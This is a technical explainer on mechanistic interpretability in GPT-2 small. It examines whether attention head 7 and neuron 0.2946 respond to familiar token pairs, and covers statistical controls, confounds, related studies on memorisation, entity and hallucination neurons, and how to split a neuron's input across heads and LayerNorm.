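The share of attention on the previous token is the most direct measure of the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar pairs. Entropy adds information about how the head distributes the rest, but it can mislead on its own because it doesn't depend on which token gets the attention. In "hot brown dog", with the kernel from the example, suppose " hot" has a content factor of $e^4$. Then " dog" puts 86% of its attention on " hot", two tokens back, and only 5% on " brown". The entropy is low, as it would be for a familiar pair, even though little of the attention is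 on the previous token.

A third measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two attention patterns. Between the first and last rows of the table it is 0.66, meaning that 66% of the attention has moved. Gibson uses this distance to bound how much a shift in attention can change a head's contribution to a neuron. If both patterns cover the same tokens, the change is at most the distance times the gap between the largest and smallest token contributions.

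### What to hold constant

The familiar and unfamiliar pairs in the LessWrong post share no tokens, so the difference in attention could come from the prefixes, the suffixes or how well the two fit together.

Swapping the second tokens of two familiar pairs would help distinguish between these explanations. For example, "hot dog" and "real estate" would become "hot estate" and "real dog". The researcher would put all four pairs at the same position in the same text. "Hot dog" and "real dog" share a second token, so its query is identical and only the first token's key changes. "Hot dog" and "hot estate" share a first token, so its key stays the same and the second token's query changes.

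For each of the four texts, let $L$ be the logarithm of the attention on the prefix divided by the attention on some fixed earlier token. The softmax denominator cancels in this ratio, and combining the four values gives

$$L_{\text{hot dog}} - L_{\text{real dog}} - L_{\text{hot estate}} + L_{\text{real estate}} = \frac{(q_{\text{dog}} - q_{\text{estate}})\cdot(k_{\text{hot}} - k_{\text{real}})}{\sqrt{64}}$$

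Any part of the score that depends only on the prefix or only on the suffix cancels, leaving the fit between the tokens and a small effect of position from LayerNorm's divisor. If the result were clearly positive on average over many such sets of four, head 7 would be responding to the fit. A few sets would not be enough, since a swapped pair can also happen to match well.

The position matters because a bare prompt of two tokens would put " hot" at the very start, where GPT-2's position embedding is highly unusual. With only two tokens, the head also couldn't spread its attention over five. The last of the 1,024 positions is also a bad choice. Kamoda and colleagues found that the position-position term is flat there, but not at the positions just before it. They suspect this position is undertrained because GPT-2 never had to predict a 1,025th token.

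Keeping the surrounding text fixed is especially important for a local head. Gibson's analysis treats the earlier tokens as independent random draws, so the variance of the softmax denominator is proportional to the sum of the squared kernel values at those positions. This sum is 0.13 for the local kernel in the example and about 0.002 for a kernel uniform over 500 tokens. If the content factors vary equally in both cases, the standard deviation of the denominator is about eight times as large for the local head. Changing one neighbouring word can therefore noticeably alter the attention on the prefix, even though the pair is the same.

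### Rare tokens attract attention anyway

A prefix can also draw attention just because it is rare. Kamoda and colleagues compared the token self-assertion term with token counts in OpenWebText and found a rank correlation of −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1. Rare tokens therefore tend to attract head 7's attention regardless of which token follows.

This could easily look like recognition. Suppose a rare prefix appears among common words such as " the" and " of", and its rarity alone gives it a lead of 2 points. In the invented example, it would get 76% of the attention without matching the suffix. A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the lead, so the real effect might be smaller or larger.

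Rarity probably works against the contrast reported for the ten pairs in the LessWrong post. The prefixes of the unfamiliar pairs, such as " Shark", " Arctic" and " Bottle", are likely to be rarer than those of the familiar pairs, such as " George", " hot" and " real", so rarity alone should draw more attention to them. Head 7 nevertheless spreads its attention on the unfamiliar pairs, which makes the contrast somewhat more credible. A test that compared names such as " Barack Obama" with random pairs of common words could find a contrast even if head 7 responded only to rarity. In the four-way comparison, the effect of a prefix's rarity cancels because it is the same before either suffix.

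### Memorised paragraphs

Researchers have also looked for differences in attention on much longer familiar text. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues studied GPT-Neo 125M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (March 2024). They gave it the first 50 tokens of 100-token paragraphs from its training data and let it continue with the most likely token at each step. The model reproduced the remaining 50 tokens exactly for 442 paragraphs, which they counted as memorised. They compared these with 12,422 paragraphs on which the model got at most the first ten of those tokens right.

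Stoehr and colleagues computed which weights they would have to change to disrupt the memorised paragraphs without disrupting the others, and the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer) was the most strongly involved. From the first generated token, this head attended to distinctive words such as "Subscribe", "Washington" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attended more to punctuation and stop words. When they ranked the tokens of each paragraph by corpus frequency, the correlation between rank and the head's total attention was −0.97.

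This correlation shows that the head attends more to rare tokens, as head 7 does, but with a stronger preference. It doesn't show that the head attends differently when a paragraph is familiar, because Stoehr and colleagues calculated it over all the paragraphs together. The two correlations aren't directly comparable, however, because adding up attention over thousands of paragraphs removes most of the noise.

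A head that attends to rare words in every paragraph could still help the model recall some paragraphs. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might identify a paragraph by a "bag of its rare words" and use this to look up the continuation. In one example that fits this idea, they replaced the word "email" with a random token, and the model's continuation matched the original for 45 fewer tokens, even though the word was about 20 tokens before the continuation began.

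Later work gives mixed support for the idea that a single head is crucial. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for such a head in the Pythia models. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, zeroing one head removed most verbatim recall. With head 0 of the first layer zeroed, the model could still recover only six of 64 memorised sequences. Its loss on other text also rose by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), so the head is not used only for memorised text. In models of 1.4 billion parameters or more, they found no such head.

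Summarising earlier work, *Guess or Recall?* (2025) similarly describes the memory of a paragraph as distributed across many triggers in the text and entangled with the model's general abilities. To test this, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They chose the heads so that the model would still predict Wikipedia text well. The number of memorised sequences it reproduced from a 16-token prompt fell from 5,590 to 315. Removing a different set of 558 heads, chosen to preserve performance on another benchmark, reduced the number to 1,334. This suggests that no single small group of heads is responsible for the recall.

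Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro compared attention on memorised and non-memorised text directly, which the 2024 study did not. In GPT-2-XL, heads put more than 95% of their attention on one position 1.76 times as often on memorised text as on non-memorised text. In Pythia-2.8B, they did so 1.40 times as often. Different heads also concentrated on the same position more often on memorised text.

Entropy differed much less between memorised and other text. In GPT-2-XL, it averaged 1.27 per head on memorised text and 1.30 on other text. In Pythia-2.8B, the averages were 2.08 and 2.21, respectively. After the 729 heads were removed, average entropy in GPT-2-XL was higher on memorised text, although near-total concentration was still 1.32 times as common there. So an average over all heads and positions can hide a difference that appears only in the sharpest attention patterns.

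These results resemble the contrast in head 7, but the two groups of text differ in more than familiarity. The memorised text was also far more predictable, with a gap between the model's two highest output scores about four times as large as on other text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that they didn't match the groups for predictability and that their evidence is correlational. Repetition within a text could also matter, because it can produce sharp attention in induction heads. Eichin and colleagues removed sequences with repeating parts before their analysis, and a similar filter would make the attention comparison more convincing.

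## Which early neurons respond to familiar pairs, and how are they found?

When head 7's attention shifts, the head's contribution to the residual stream changes, and the 3,072 MLP neurons in the same layer are the first components that can respond. The LessWrong post with the ten pairs searches these neurons for one that is active on familiar pairs and inactive on unfamiliar ones. The idea came from work like that of Ferrando and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to find such signals in larger models, but the search uses only GPT-2 small's own neurons.

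### A search with ten pairs

The search compares the known pairs " George Bush", " hot dog", " Social Security", " real estate" and " Air Force" with the unknown pairs " Shark car", " Hot cat", " Arctic vine", " Time swing" and " Bottle Loop". Three pairs from each list are used to select neurons, and the other two are kept for a check. A neuron passes if its activation, the output of GELU, is below 0.05 on every unknown pair and above 0 on every known pair. Only neuron 0.2946 passes in the first layer.

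Because the two thresholds overlap, an activation of 0.02 counts as active on a known pair and inactive on an unknown one. A neuron that stayed at 0.02 on all ten inputs would therefore pass without distinguishing known pairs from unknown ones. Neuron 0.2946 doesn't seem to be a borderline case. *Enumerating objects a model “knows” using entity-detection features*, the earlier version of the post, reports that the neuron typically activates at about +2.0 on known pairs and near zero on unknown ones.

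The earlier version also gives a different account of how the neuron was found. Its author found a small set of such neurons by trial and error and presented 0.2946 as one example. In a comment under the post, the author recalls looking at fewer than five examples and then checking the neuron on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the texts on which a neuron is most active. Two of the five known pairs in the ten-pair search, " real estate" and " Air Force", were also on a list of familiar pairs that the earlier version had extracted using the neuron. The search shows that a simple rule can pick out 0.2946, but it isn't an independent discovery, because the author already knew the neuron.

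The two versions also give different counts of these neurons, possibly because the rule is strict. A neuron that is active on 80% of familiar pairs and inactive on 90% of unfamiliar ones would satisfy the rule on all ten pairs only 19% of the time ($0.8^5 \times 0.9^5$). If the layer contained five such neurons, the search would find about one of them on average.

### How many neurons would pass by chance?

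With thousands of neurons and only a few inputs, some neurons could pass by luck. If each of the 3,072 neurons fired independently on a share $p$ of all inputs, the expected number that fire on all $k$ known pairs and on none of the $k$ unknown pairs would be

$$3072\,p^k(1-p)^k$$

| Share of inputs on which a neuron fires | Expected passes on six pairs | Expected passes on ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
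| 50% | 48 | 3 |
| 30% | 28 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 13 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.02 |

The LessWrong post doesn't specify whether 0.2946 was the only neuron left after six pairs or after all ten. At a firing rate of 50%, it would be unsurprising for one neuron to remain by chance in either case. At 10%, it would still be normal for one or two to remain by chance after six pairs, but there would be only a 1-in-50 chance of one remaining after all ten.

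The size of a neuron's activation is stronger evidence than whether it passes the rule. If a typical neuron exceeded +1 on 1% of inputs, we would expect only 0.003 neurons to do so on all three known pairs. The earlier version similarly argues that a small test set should be enough because very few first-layer neurons reach +2.0 on most inputs. But the published rule accepts any activation above 0, so it doesn't take size into account.

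Real neurons also differ from independent coin flips in how widely their firing rates vary. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, recorded neurons in replications of GPT-2 small and medium on 100 million tokens. They found that some neurons fire rarely, while those with very high rates are mostly in the first quarter of the layers. Neurons that fire about half the time account for most of the chance passes. If a tenth of the first layer's neurons fired at that rate, those 307 neurons alone would produce about five chance passes on six pairs and 0.3 on ten.

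Other neurons have almost no chance of passing. The most common type in that study was the unigram neuron, which fires when the current token is one particular word or part of a word. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers. To pass the search, a unigram neuron would have to respond to five different tokens (" Bush", " dog", " Security", " estate" and " Force"). Many unigram neurons also have near-duplicates, which don't change the expected number of lucky passes but make them come in clusters.

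A researcher could avoid guessing the firing rates by relabelling the pairs. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten pairs "known", and the researcher could count how many neurons pass under each labelling. If arbitrary labellings usually produced one or more neurons, finding one under the true labelling would be weak evidence that it responds to familiarity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the related test of running the same analysis on a network with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to react to photographs of people because the analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Both tests would take little compute on GPT-2 small, but neither version of the post reports either.

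### What else separates the two lists

Even if the result isn't due to luck, the neuron could be responding to something other than familiarity. If the known pairs share some other property that the unknown pairs lack, a neuron that responds to that property would also respond similarly to the known pairs. The chance calculation doesn't account for this.

Capital letters are one such property. In every known pair, both tokens have the same case, as in " George Bush" and " hot dog". In four of the five unknown pairs, all except " Bottle Loop", a capitalised token comes before a lower-case one. A neuron that responded only to matching case would therefore sort nine of the ten pairs correctly. However, the earlier version's extracted list includes " Real estate" and " Hot dogs", which suggests that 0.2946 doesn't depend on matching case.

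The neuron may also be responding to topic. " George Bush", " Social Security" and " Air Force" would all fit in a US political news story, while none of the unknown pairs would. This is a concern because, according to the earlier version, Neuronpedia suggests that the neuron has some preference for American topics. The extracted list is again somewhat reassuring because it includes " Tony Blair", " Hong Kong" and " Crystal Palace".

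It is harder to rule out that a neuron responds to the second token alone. Words such as " Security", " estate" and " Force" often end a fixed expression, whereas " vine" and " swing" seldom do and are probably rarer in general, so a neuron that ignored the first token could still pass. Swapping second tokens, as in the four-way comparison for attention, would test this. The next step in the analysis, splitting the neuron's input by source, addresses the same question.

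Five unfamiliar pairs also provide little evidence about how often the neuron fires by mistake. A neuron that fired on 45% of all unfamiliar pairs would still have a 5% chance of not firing on any of the five, and with 3,072 neurons in the search, some could pass by chance.

### Compound words in the Pythia models

According to the LessWrong post, an earlier method called sparse probing inspired the search. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations, and a sparse probe uses only a few neurons, or just one. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes to look for neurons that respond to compound words in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

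The researchers began with the thousand most common two-word sequences in a test corpus and kept those in which neither word strongly predicted the other. From these they picked by hand 21 compounds that mean something different from their separate words, such as "social security", "blood pressure" and "prime factors". For each compound, they aimed to collect 2,000 passages of 24 tokens ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by some other word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by some other word. The probe then had to distinguish the compound from the other passages using activations at the last token. The negative examples provide a control that the ten pairs lack, because a neuron that responds to "security" alone would also fire on thousands of them.

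For each compound, many single neurons were almost perfect classifiers. But when Gurnee and colleagues tested the same neurons on much more text, the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated sequences. Neuron 111 in the second layer of the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but also to "International Coven", the beginning of a longer name. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

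An invented example shows how a neuron can do well in one test and badly in the other. Suppose it fires on every "social security" and on 0.1% of everything else. Among 2,000 positive and 8,000 negative passages, it would make about eight mistakes, and 99.6% of its activations would be correct. If "social security" occurs once in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, it would fire by mistake about 100 times for each correct activation.

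Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model overcomes this by combining neurons. They found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security", but each also responded to many other sequences. Those other sequences mostly differed between neurons, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other sequence they observed. This is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition suits token pairs particularly well because only one pair can end at a given position, so two pairs that share a neuron never activate it at the same position.

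These results don't transfer directly to GPT-2's first layer. The examples come from Pythia's second layer onward, because its first-layer neurons receive only the current token. The results are still a reason for caution about the Neuronpedia check, since the strongest activations of neuron 111 would have given a misleading idea of what it does.

### Starting from the neuron

Sparse probing starts from a pair and looks for neurons that respond to it. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, instead recorded when each neuron fired and looked for what had triggered it. They studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT neurons output exactly zero when inactive, so no threshold is needed to decide whether one has fired.

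On more than 5 million tokens, they counted how many tokens, pairs or triples it took to account for 95% of a neuron's activations. They classed a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, most of them covering variants of a single word. For three-token sequences, they allowed up to 50 triggering sequences per neuron. Larger models had more of these detectors too, and the number of sequences they covered jumped at 30 billion parameters.

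More than 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model never fired on a collection of over 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers can have neurons dedicated to particular words and phrases because there are relatively few such patterns, and that larger models have more neurons available for this. If so, a model as small as GPT-2 small would have few neurons dedicated to single pairs.

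This method can't find a neuron that responds to familiar pairs in general. Such a neuron would respond to thousands of pairs, so no short list could account for 95% of its activations, and it would seem to have no clear role.

### Entity cells

After 2023, many researchers turned from single neurons to sparse autoencoders, hoping for units that are easier to interpret. Recent work has revived interest in neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoders do. On one test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

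Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons dedicated to a single person, place or work, which they call entity cells. They put each of 200 well-known names into prompts such as "The location of Donald Trump" and measured every neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised each activation against 399 generic prompts to get $z$, and ranked the neurons by

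$$S = \frac{\bar{z}^{\,2}}{\mathrm{sd}(z)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The score is high when a neuron is strongly active across prompts about the same entity and its activation hardly varies. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the top neuron was in one of the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the names.

A high score doesn't show that the model uses the neuron, so Yona and colleagues tested this by changing neurons' activations. When they multiplied the activation of the top neuron for Barack Obama by −3, a normalised measure of the model's recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. They then replaced names in questions with "X", set the activations at that position to an average over entities, and switched on a single entity's cells. A correct answer was among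 the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's cell.

This causal evidence is much stronger than any published for 0.2946, but it has weaknesses. The score used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron could rank first because its two activations happened to be almost equal. Yona and colleagues also chose the best of nine injection strengths for each entity, which they acknowledge may inflate the success rate. The results were weaker outside the Qwen family. In Llama 3.1 8B, 40 of the 200 neurons passed the first test and five of those passed the second. In OLMo-7B, the numbers were 37 and 23.

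An entity cell also needn't recognise a sequence of tokens. Many of the names are single words such as "Paris", and for longer names the last token might be enough. In the published list of cells, "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid" share a cell, as do "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", so those cells may be responding mainly to the last word. But "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different cells, which suggests that the word before can matter.

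### Interchangeable neurons

A neuron that predicts a property may not be the only one that does. For example, *H-Neurons* (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict whether it will hallucinate, or make up facts, including when the question is about something that doesn't exist.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search with some changes in Google's Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They again found small sets of predictive neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, however, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with neurons the search had not selected. The sets found on resampled data also overlapped only partly. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a method that favours short lists picks one of them more or less arbitrarily.

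The choice of examples also matters. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested such neurons across six domains, including law, finance and science. Classifiers built on them had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the domain where they were trained but only 0.563 in others.

Both problems could affect neuron 0.2946. The earlier version describes it as one of several similar neurons, so the search may have selected it because of the particular ten pairs used. Repeating the search with many other sets of ten pairs would show how often the same neuron is selected.

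### What kind of neuron is 0.2946?

A neuron that fires on "hot dog" could respond only to that pair, to several unrelated pairs including it, or to familiar pairs in general. A neuron that responds only to that pair identifies it alone, while neurons that each respond to several unrelated pairs can identify it together, as the three "social security" neurons do for their pair. A neuron that responds to familiar pairs in general could help with recognition but not with detokenization.

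Neuron 0.2946 is not dedicated to one pair, since it responds to names, foods and institutions. It is also unlikely to respond to only a small assortment of pairs, because a neuron that fired on a random 10% of familiar pairs would have a 1-in-100,000 chance of firing on all five known ones. Even among 3,072 such neurons, the chance of finding one that did would be about 3%. According to the earlier version, 0.2946 responds to a large percentage of the known pairs tested, but not all of them. It therefore appears to be an imperfect familiarity neuron that leans towards American topics. The post says the neuron also responds to other things, and suggests that the MLP layer probably combines several neurons like it.

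A neuron that responds to a large assortment of familiar pairs differs in degree from one that responds to familiarity in general, and neither version of the post gives the percentages needed to tell which this one is. A researcher could measure them by running the neuron on a thousand common expressions and on the same expressions with their second tokens swapped. If it fired on 70% of the real pairs and 5% of the swapped ones, it would be fair to call it a "familiarity neuron". If it fired on 70% and 60%, that would mean it responds mostly to individual tokens.

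## How is a neuron's input divided among heads and the residual stream?

To test whether neuron 0.2946 responds only to the second token of a pair, a researcher can split its pre-activation into the contributions from each attention head and from the skip connection in the residual stream, then check which ones differ between familiar and unfamiliar pairs. If only the second token mattered, the skip contribution would account for the whole difference, and the heads that attend to the first token would add about the same amount in both cases.

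### One term per source

The vector that enters the MLP layer at position $i$ is the token embedding plus the position embedding, the outputs of the 12 heads and a bias:

$$r_i = e_i + p_i + \sum_{h=0}^{11}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha^h_{ij}\,v^h_j W^h_O + b_O$$

Here $v^h_j$ is head $h$'s value vector for position $j$, $W^h_O$ is the head's output matrix, and $b_O$ is the same at every position. As with the queries and keys, the fixed part of LayerNorm folds into the neuron's weights, giving new input weights $w'$ and a new bias $b'$. Only the division by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of $r_i$, remains. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the pre-activation is

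$$z = \underbrace{\frac{e_i\cdot w'}{\sigma_i}}_{\text{skip}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_i\cdot w'}{\sigma_i}}_{\text{position}} + \sum_{h=0}^{11} c_h + \underbrace{\frac{b_O\cdot w'}{\sigma_i} + b'}_{\text{bias}}$$

This equation is exact when $\sigma_i$ is the value from the actual run. It is approximate for predicting the effect of changing one source, because $\sigma_i$ would change too.

Written out in full, Gibson's attention-weighted average of token contributions is

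$$c_h = \mathbb{E}_{j\sim\alpha^h_i}\!\left[\frac{VO^h(j,x_j)\cdot w'}{\sigma_i}\right]$$

The vector $VO^h(j,x_j)$ is what the head would add to the stream if it attended only to token $x_j$ at position $j$, so the fraction in brackets is the token contribution. A head's contribution is an average of token contributions, so it lies between the smallest and the largest token contribution in the text.

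If we ignore position and the divisor, one matrix multiplication gives the contributions of all 50,257 tokens to a neuron through a given head. These contributions can be more informative than the texts that activate the neuron most. For example, neuron 0.704 gets positive contributions from British spellings such as "colour" and negative ones from American spellings such as "color". The web post *Positional kernels of attention heads* reports that this neuron's strongest activations are mostly on price lists full of pound signs, which has led some automated methods to label it a currency neuron.

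### Heads that repeat the current token

*Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, another web post, works out what duplicate-token heads such as 1 and 5 add to the stream. Suppose the copies of " dog" are at positions $i_1, i_2, \dots$ and get attention $a_1, a_2, \dots$, which adds up to one. The head's output is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(e_{\text{dog}} + \sum_k a_k\, p_{i_k}\Big)W^h_V W^h_O$$

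where $\sigma$ is the LayerNorm divisor before the attention layer. The first part is the embedding of " dog" multiplied by a fixed matrix, so it belongs with the skip contribution.

This grouping may matter more than the skip term. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, a related post, gives a value of 0.15 to 0.175 for the divisor before the attention layer, while *Duplicate token neurons* gives about 1.2 for the divisor before the MLP. If the two figures are comparable, the attention layer makes the vector about seven times as long, and the original embedding is only a small part of what the neuron receives. Much of the information about the current token may then arrive through heads such as head 1.

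The second part of the formula depends on the positions of the copies and isn't always negligible. For neuron 0.1168, head 5's contribution falls roughly linearly with the position it attends to. *Duplicate token neurons* estimates that copies an average of 100 tokens back raise this neuron's activation by about 1.0. A shift of that size in neuron 0.2946 could change whether it counts as active. It is therefore safer to treat heads 1 and 5 as part of the skip contribution only when the test text contains the second token just once.

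### Heads that average over the text

Heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 spread their attention over roughly the last 50 tokens. If one of them gives the previous token 2% of its attention, replacing that token with one whose token contribution is 4 points lower lowers the head's contribution by 0.08. That is too little to separate "hot dog" from "real dog". However, six such changes could add up, and a prefix with a high content factor would get more than 2% of the attention.

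These heads can still affect the neuron through the topic of the text. Gibson approximated their combined contribution by a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens, with " the" as the current token. Across neurons that respond to context, the median correlation with the true contribution was 0.95. The broad heads therefore mostly add an amount that depends on the general vocabulary of a passage. This might explain some of neuron 0.2946's preference for American topics. The same pair could also get a higher pre-activation in an article about Congress than in a recipe.

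Keeping the surrounding text fixed removes most of this effect from a comparison of two pairs. In short prompts, the special token that marks the start of a text also helps because, according to *Contextual attention heads*, its content factor is large enough to weaken the broad heads' effect over about the first 50 tokens.

The same post lists head 11 separately, as having an uncertain role.

### What head 7 adds to neuron 0.2946

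In the LessWrong post's plot of contributions to neuron 0.2946, head 7 matters most of the three local heads, adding a large positive amount on known pairs and a large negative amount on unknown ones. The earlier version, *Enumerating objects a model "knows"*, lists head 1, head 7 and the direct path from the embedding as the key components. The two accounts agree if one counts head 1 as part of the skip contribution.

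The difference doesn't come from the skip contribution alone, which is evidence that the neuron doesn't respond only to the second token. However, head 7 can also attend to the current token, and that part of its contribution depends on " dog", not " hot". Splitting head 7's contribution by attended position would separate this part from the rest, but the post doesn't report that split. It describes the contributions in words and a plot without listing the values.

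A head can contribute negatively only if some of the tokens it attends to contribute negatively. The LessWrong post suggests that good prefixes contribute positively and function words and other non-prefixes contribute negatively. The sign of head 7's contribution would then change because its attention moves from the prefix to other tokens, which is one step in the post's three-check account of recognition.

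### A worked example

An invented example shows how attention can turn the neuron on or off. Suppose the skip contribution, including heads 1 and 5, is +0.8 and the bias is −1.5. Through head 7, the token contribution is +3.0 for the prefix and −1.0 for every other token. The remaining heads and the position term add nothing.

In the earlier invented example of head 7's attention, the prefix got a share of 0.96 when it matched the suffix and 0.30 when it didn't. For the familiar pair, the head therefore contributes

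$$0.96 \times 3.0 + 0.04 \times (-1.0) = 2.84$$

and the pre-activation is $0.8 - 1.5 + 2.84 = 2.14$. For the unfamiliar pair, the head contributes $0.30 \times 3.0 + 0.70 \times (-1.0) = 0.20$, and the pre-activation is −0.50.

GELU multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. It turns 2.14 into 2.11 and −0.50 into −0.15. The value 2.11 is close to the activation of about +2.0 that the earlier version reports for known pairs.

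| Share on prefix | Head 7's contribution | Pre-activation | Activation after GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| 0.54 | 1.16 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 0.76 | 2.04 | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| 0.90 | 2.60 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| 0.96 | 2.84 | 2.14 | 2.11 |

The pre-activation rises linearly with the prefix's share and crosses zero at 42.5%. Between the two extremes, the neuron is partly active, so a pair that matches moderately well would produce an intermediate response.

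Both pairs in the example have an equally good prefix, so attention alone causes the difference. The prefixes in the real pairs may not be equally good. If an unfamiliar prefix such as " Shark" had a token contribution of −1.0, the head would contribute −1.0 however it divided its attention. The drop from the familiar pair would then be 3.84, with 2.64 from the spread of attention and 1.20 from the worse prefix. A plot of head contributions shows only the total. The LessWrong post's familiar and unfamiliar pairs share no prefixes, so either the spread of attention or worse prefixes could account for much of head 7's change of sign.

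### Where to put the zero

Whether a head's contribution is negative depends partly on convention. Since a head's attention weights add up to one, you can add 1.0 to every token contribution and subtract 1.0 from the bias without changing any pre-activation. In the worked example, the prefix would then contribute +4.0, the other tokens 0, and the bias would be −2.5. Head 7 would add 3.84 on the familiar pair and 1.20 on the unfamiliar one. Both contributions would be well above zero, but they would still differ by 2.64.

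Each head has a value bias, which contributes the same amount however the head divides its attention. An analyst can count this amount as part of the head's contribution or as part of the neuron's bias. That choice can affect the sign of head 7's contribution, but not how much the contribution changes between familiar and unfamiliar pairs, so the change is better evidence than the sign on either kind of pair.

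A researcher who ablates a head, by removing its output or replacing it with something uninformative, faces a similar choice. If they replace head 7's contribution with zero, the pre-activation is −0.70 for both pairs and the neuron is off. If they replace it with its average over the two pairs, the pre-activation is 0.82 and the activation is 0.65 for both. Both ablations remove the difference between the pairs, but only the first suggests that the neuron needs head 7 to fire.

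Averaging can also hide real contributions from some heads. In neuron 0.1168, head 5's contribution slopes downward over the course of a text, while the other heads largely cancel that slope. *Duplicate token neurons* points out that replacing each head's output with its average at the same position would hide the other heads' positional contributions. An analyst would then find head 5, and perhaps head 1, but miss the heads that offset them.

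### GELU comes after the sum

The contributions add up to the pre-activation, not to the neuron's output, so the same contribution can change the output a lot for one input and hardly at all for another. In the worked example, removing the skip contribution of +0.8 would reduce the output from 2.11 to 1.22 for the familiar pair, but would change it by only 0.03 for the unfamiliar pair.

We also can't divide the activation fairly by crediting each source with the drop its removal would cause. For the familiar pair, removing the skip contribution would lower the activation by 0.89, and removing head 7's contribution would lower it by 2.28. These drops add up to 3.17, but the activation is only 2.11. A chart of head contributions is therefore a good guide to what pushes the neuron towards its threshold, but it doesn't show how much of the output each head is responsible for.

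### The divisor depends on every source

LayerNorm complicates the division in another way, because $\sigma_i$ depends on the whole vector. A head that writes a vector orthogonal to $w'$ contributes exactly zero, but it can still affect the neuron by increasing $\sigma_i$. If it raised $\sigma_i$ from 1.2 to 1.5, every contribution from the stream would shrink by 20%. The bias of −1.5 would stay the same, so the familiar pair's pre-activation would fall from 2.14 to 1.41.

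Researchers usually freeze the divisor at its value from the original run. Gibson justifies this for the first layer by noting that the divisor changes little once the position and the current token are fixed. Comparing "hot dog" with "real dog" at the same position meets both conditions, but comparing "hot dog" with "hot cat" doesn't, because the current token changes.

Familiarity could also affect the divisor. The average of five unrelated vectors of equal length is about 45% as long as one of them, so head 7's output should be shorter when its attention is spread out. The divisor might then be slightly smaller on unfamiliar pairs, which would make the other contributions slightly larger. The effect is probably small, because 12 heads add to the stream.

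The error from freezing has a simple form. Let $R$ be the part of the dot product with $w'$ that remains after one source is removed, and let $\sigma'$ be the new divisor. The true drop in the pre-activation differs from the source's contribution by

$$\frac{R}{\sigma'} - \frac{R}{\sigma}$$

Suppose that removing a source lowers the divisor by 10%. If we remove head 7, the skip contribution grows from 0.80 to 0.89, so the neuron's input drops by 2.75. Freezing the divisor gives 2.84, an error of 3%. If we remove the skip contribution instead, head 7's contribution grows from 2.84 to 3.16, so the input drops by only 0.48, while freezing the divisor gives 0.80. Freezing is therefore most misleading for small contributions alongside large ones.

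Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this kind of error at the output of GPT-2 small. Using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they estimated each attention head's direct effect on the model's output score for the correct next token while holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed. They compared these estimates with the true effects, which they calculated by subtracting the head's output and recomputing LayerNorm. The average error was 49% of the average true effect.

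That figure doesn't apply to neuron 0.2946, because it is for the final LayerNorm, where one head's output is a small part of a sum over 12 layers. By the error formula, freezing the divisor should do badly there. Still, an error that large is a good reason to recompute the divisor in the first layer too, which takes very little computation.

### Taking LayerNorm out of the model

Changing the model is one way to avoid the problem. In their 2021 work on toy transformers, Elhage and colleagues ignored LayerNorm and expected that batch normalization, which folds completely into the weights after training, could replace it. But Baroni and colleagues note that batch normalization performs worse in language models.

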